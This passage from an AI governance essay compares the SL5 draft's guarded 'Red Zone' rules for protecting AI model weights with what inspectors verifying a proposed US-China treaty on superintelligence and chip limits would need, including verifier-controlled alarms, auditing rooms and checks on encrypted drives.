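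Even a small amount of hardware outside a monitored facility could breach a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would give inspectors ongoing physical access to monitored facilities and ban any concentration of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside them. A Blackwell GPU is equivalent to a little over two H100s, so two GB300 compute trays, with four GPUs each, would exceed the limit if they were in the same repair van.

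### Protecting an operator and verifying one

The SL5 draft, the most detailed plan for a guarded AI facility, has a different purpose, which is to stop a foreign state from stealing or sabotaging an AI company's models. It is designed for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years. Besides the shielded racks described earlier, it sets rules for whole rooms, based on US government standards for places where people handle secret intelligence.

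Thiergart and colleagues call these rooms Red Zones. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. Every entrance has two interlocking doors that let the system check one person at a time. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Sensors cover the entrances and detect movement inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away. The network has no outside connection, and the systems that hold the most sensitive models have a physical limit on how fast data can leave.

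A treaty verifier would want nearly all of this, but under different control. In the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the room. That makes sense when the company is the victim, but under a treaty the company or its government is the suspect and would be certifying itself. I inferred the second column below from that difference.

| Rule in the SL5 draft | What a treaty would need |
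|---|---|
| The operator's security staff certify the room | The verifier has to approve it as well |
| Two cleared employees are always present | At least one person present should answer to the verifier |
| Anyone without top clearance has an escort | Inspectors must be able to choose where they go |
| Alarms bring the operator's guards | Alarms must also reach the verifier, by a route the operator can't block |
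| Very large transfers leave on encrypted drives | The verifier needs some way to check what is on the drives |

The two aims can conflict under the last rule. Encryption protects the company if somebody steals a drive in transit, but it also prevents an inspector from telling a declared model from a secret one. The drives could go through the auditing room before they leave, though this would add some delay.

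Inspections also conflict with SL5 because, to the company, an official sent by a rival state to walk among its servers closely resembles the attacker SL5 is supposed to keep out. Cankaya suggests that inspection teams include people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another, and that confidential data never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

The auditing room needs the stricter protection because the verifier's computer handles the operator's models and customer data there. A leak of a few kilobits per second might be tolerable in the main hall, but Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter in the auditing room. The room could be as small as three racks, which is much easier to guard than a hall. A facility-scale scheme would therefore have an outer boundary to protect the verifier from the operator and, inside it, a boundary around the auditing room to protect the operator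 from the verifier.
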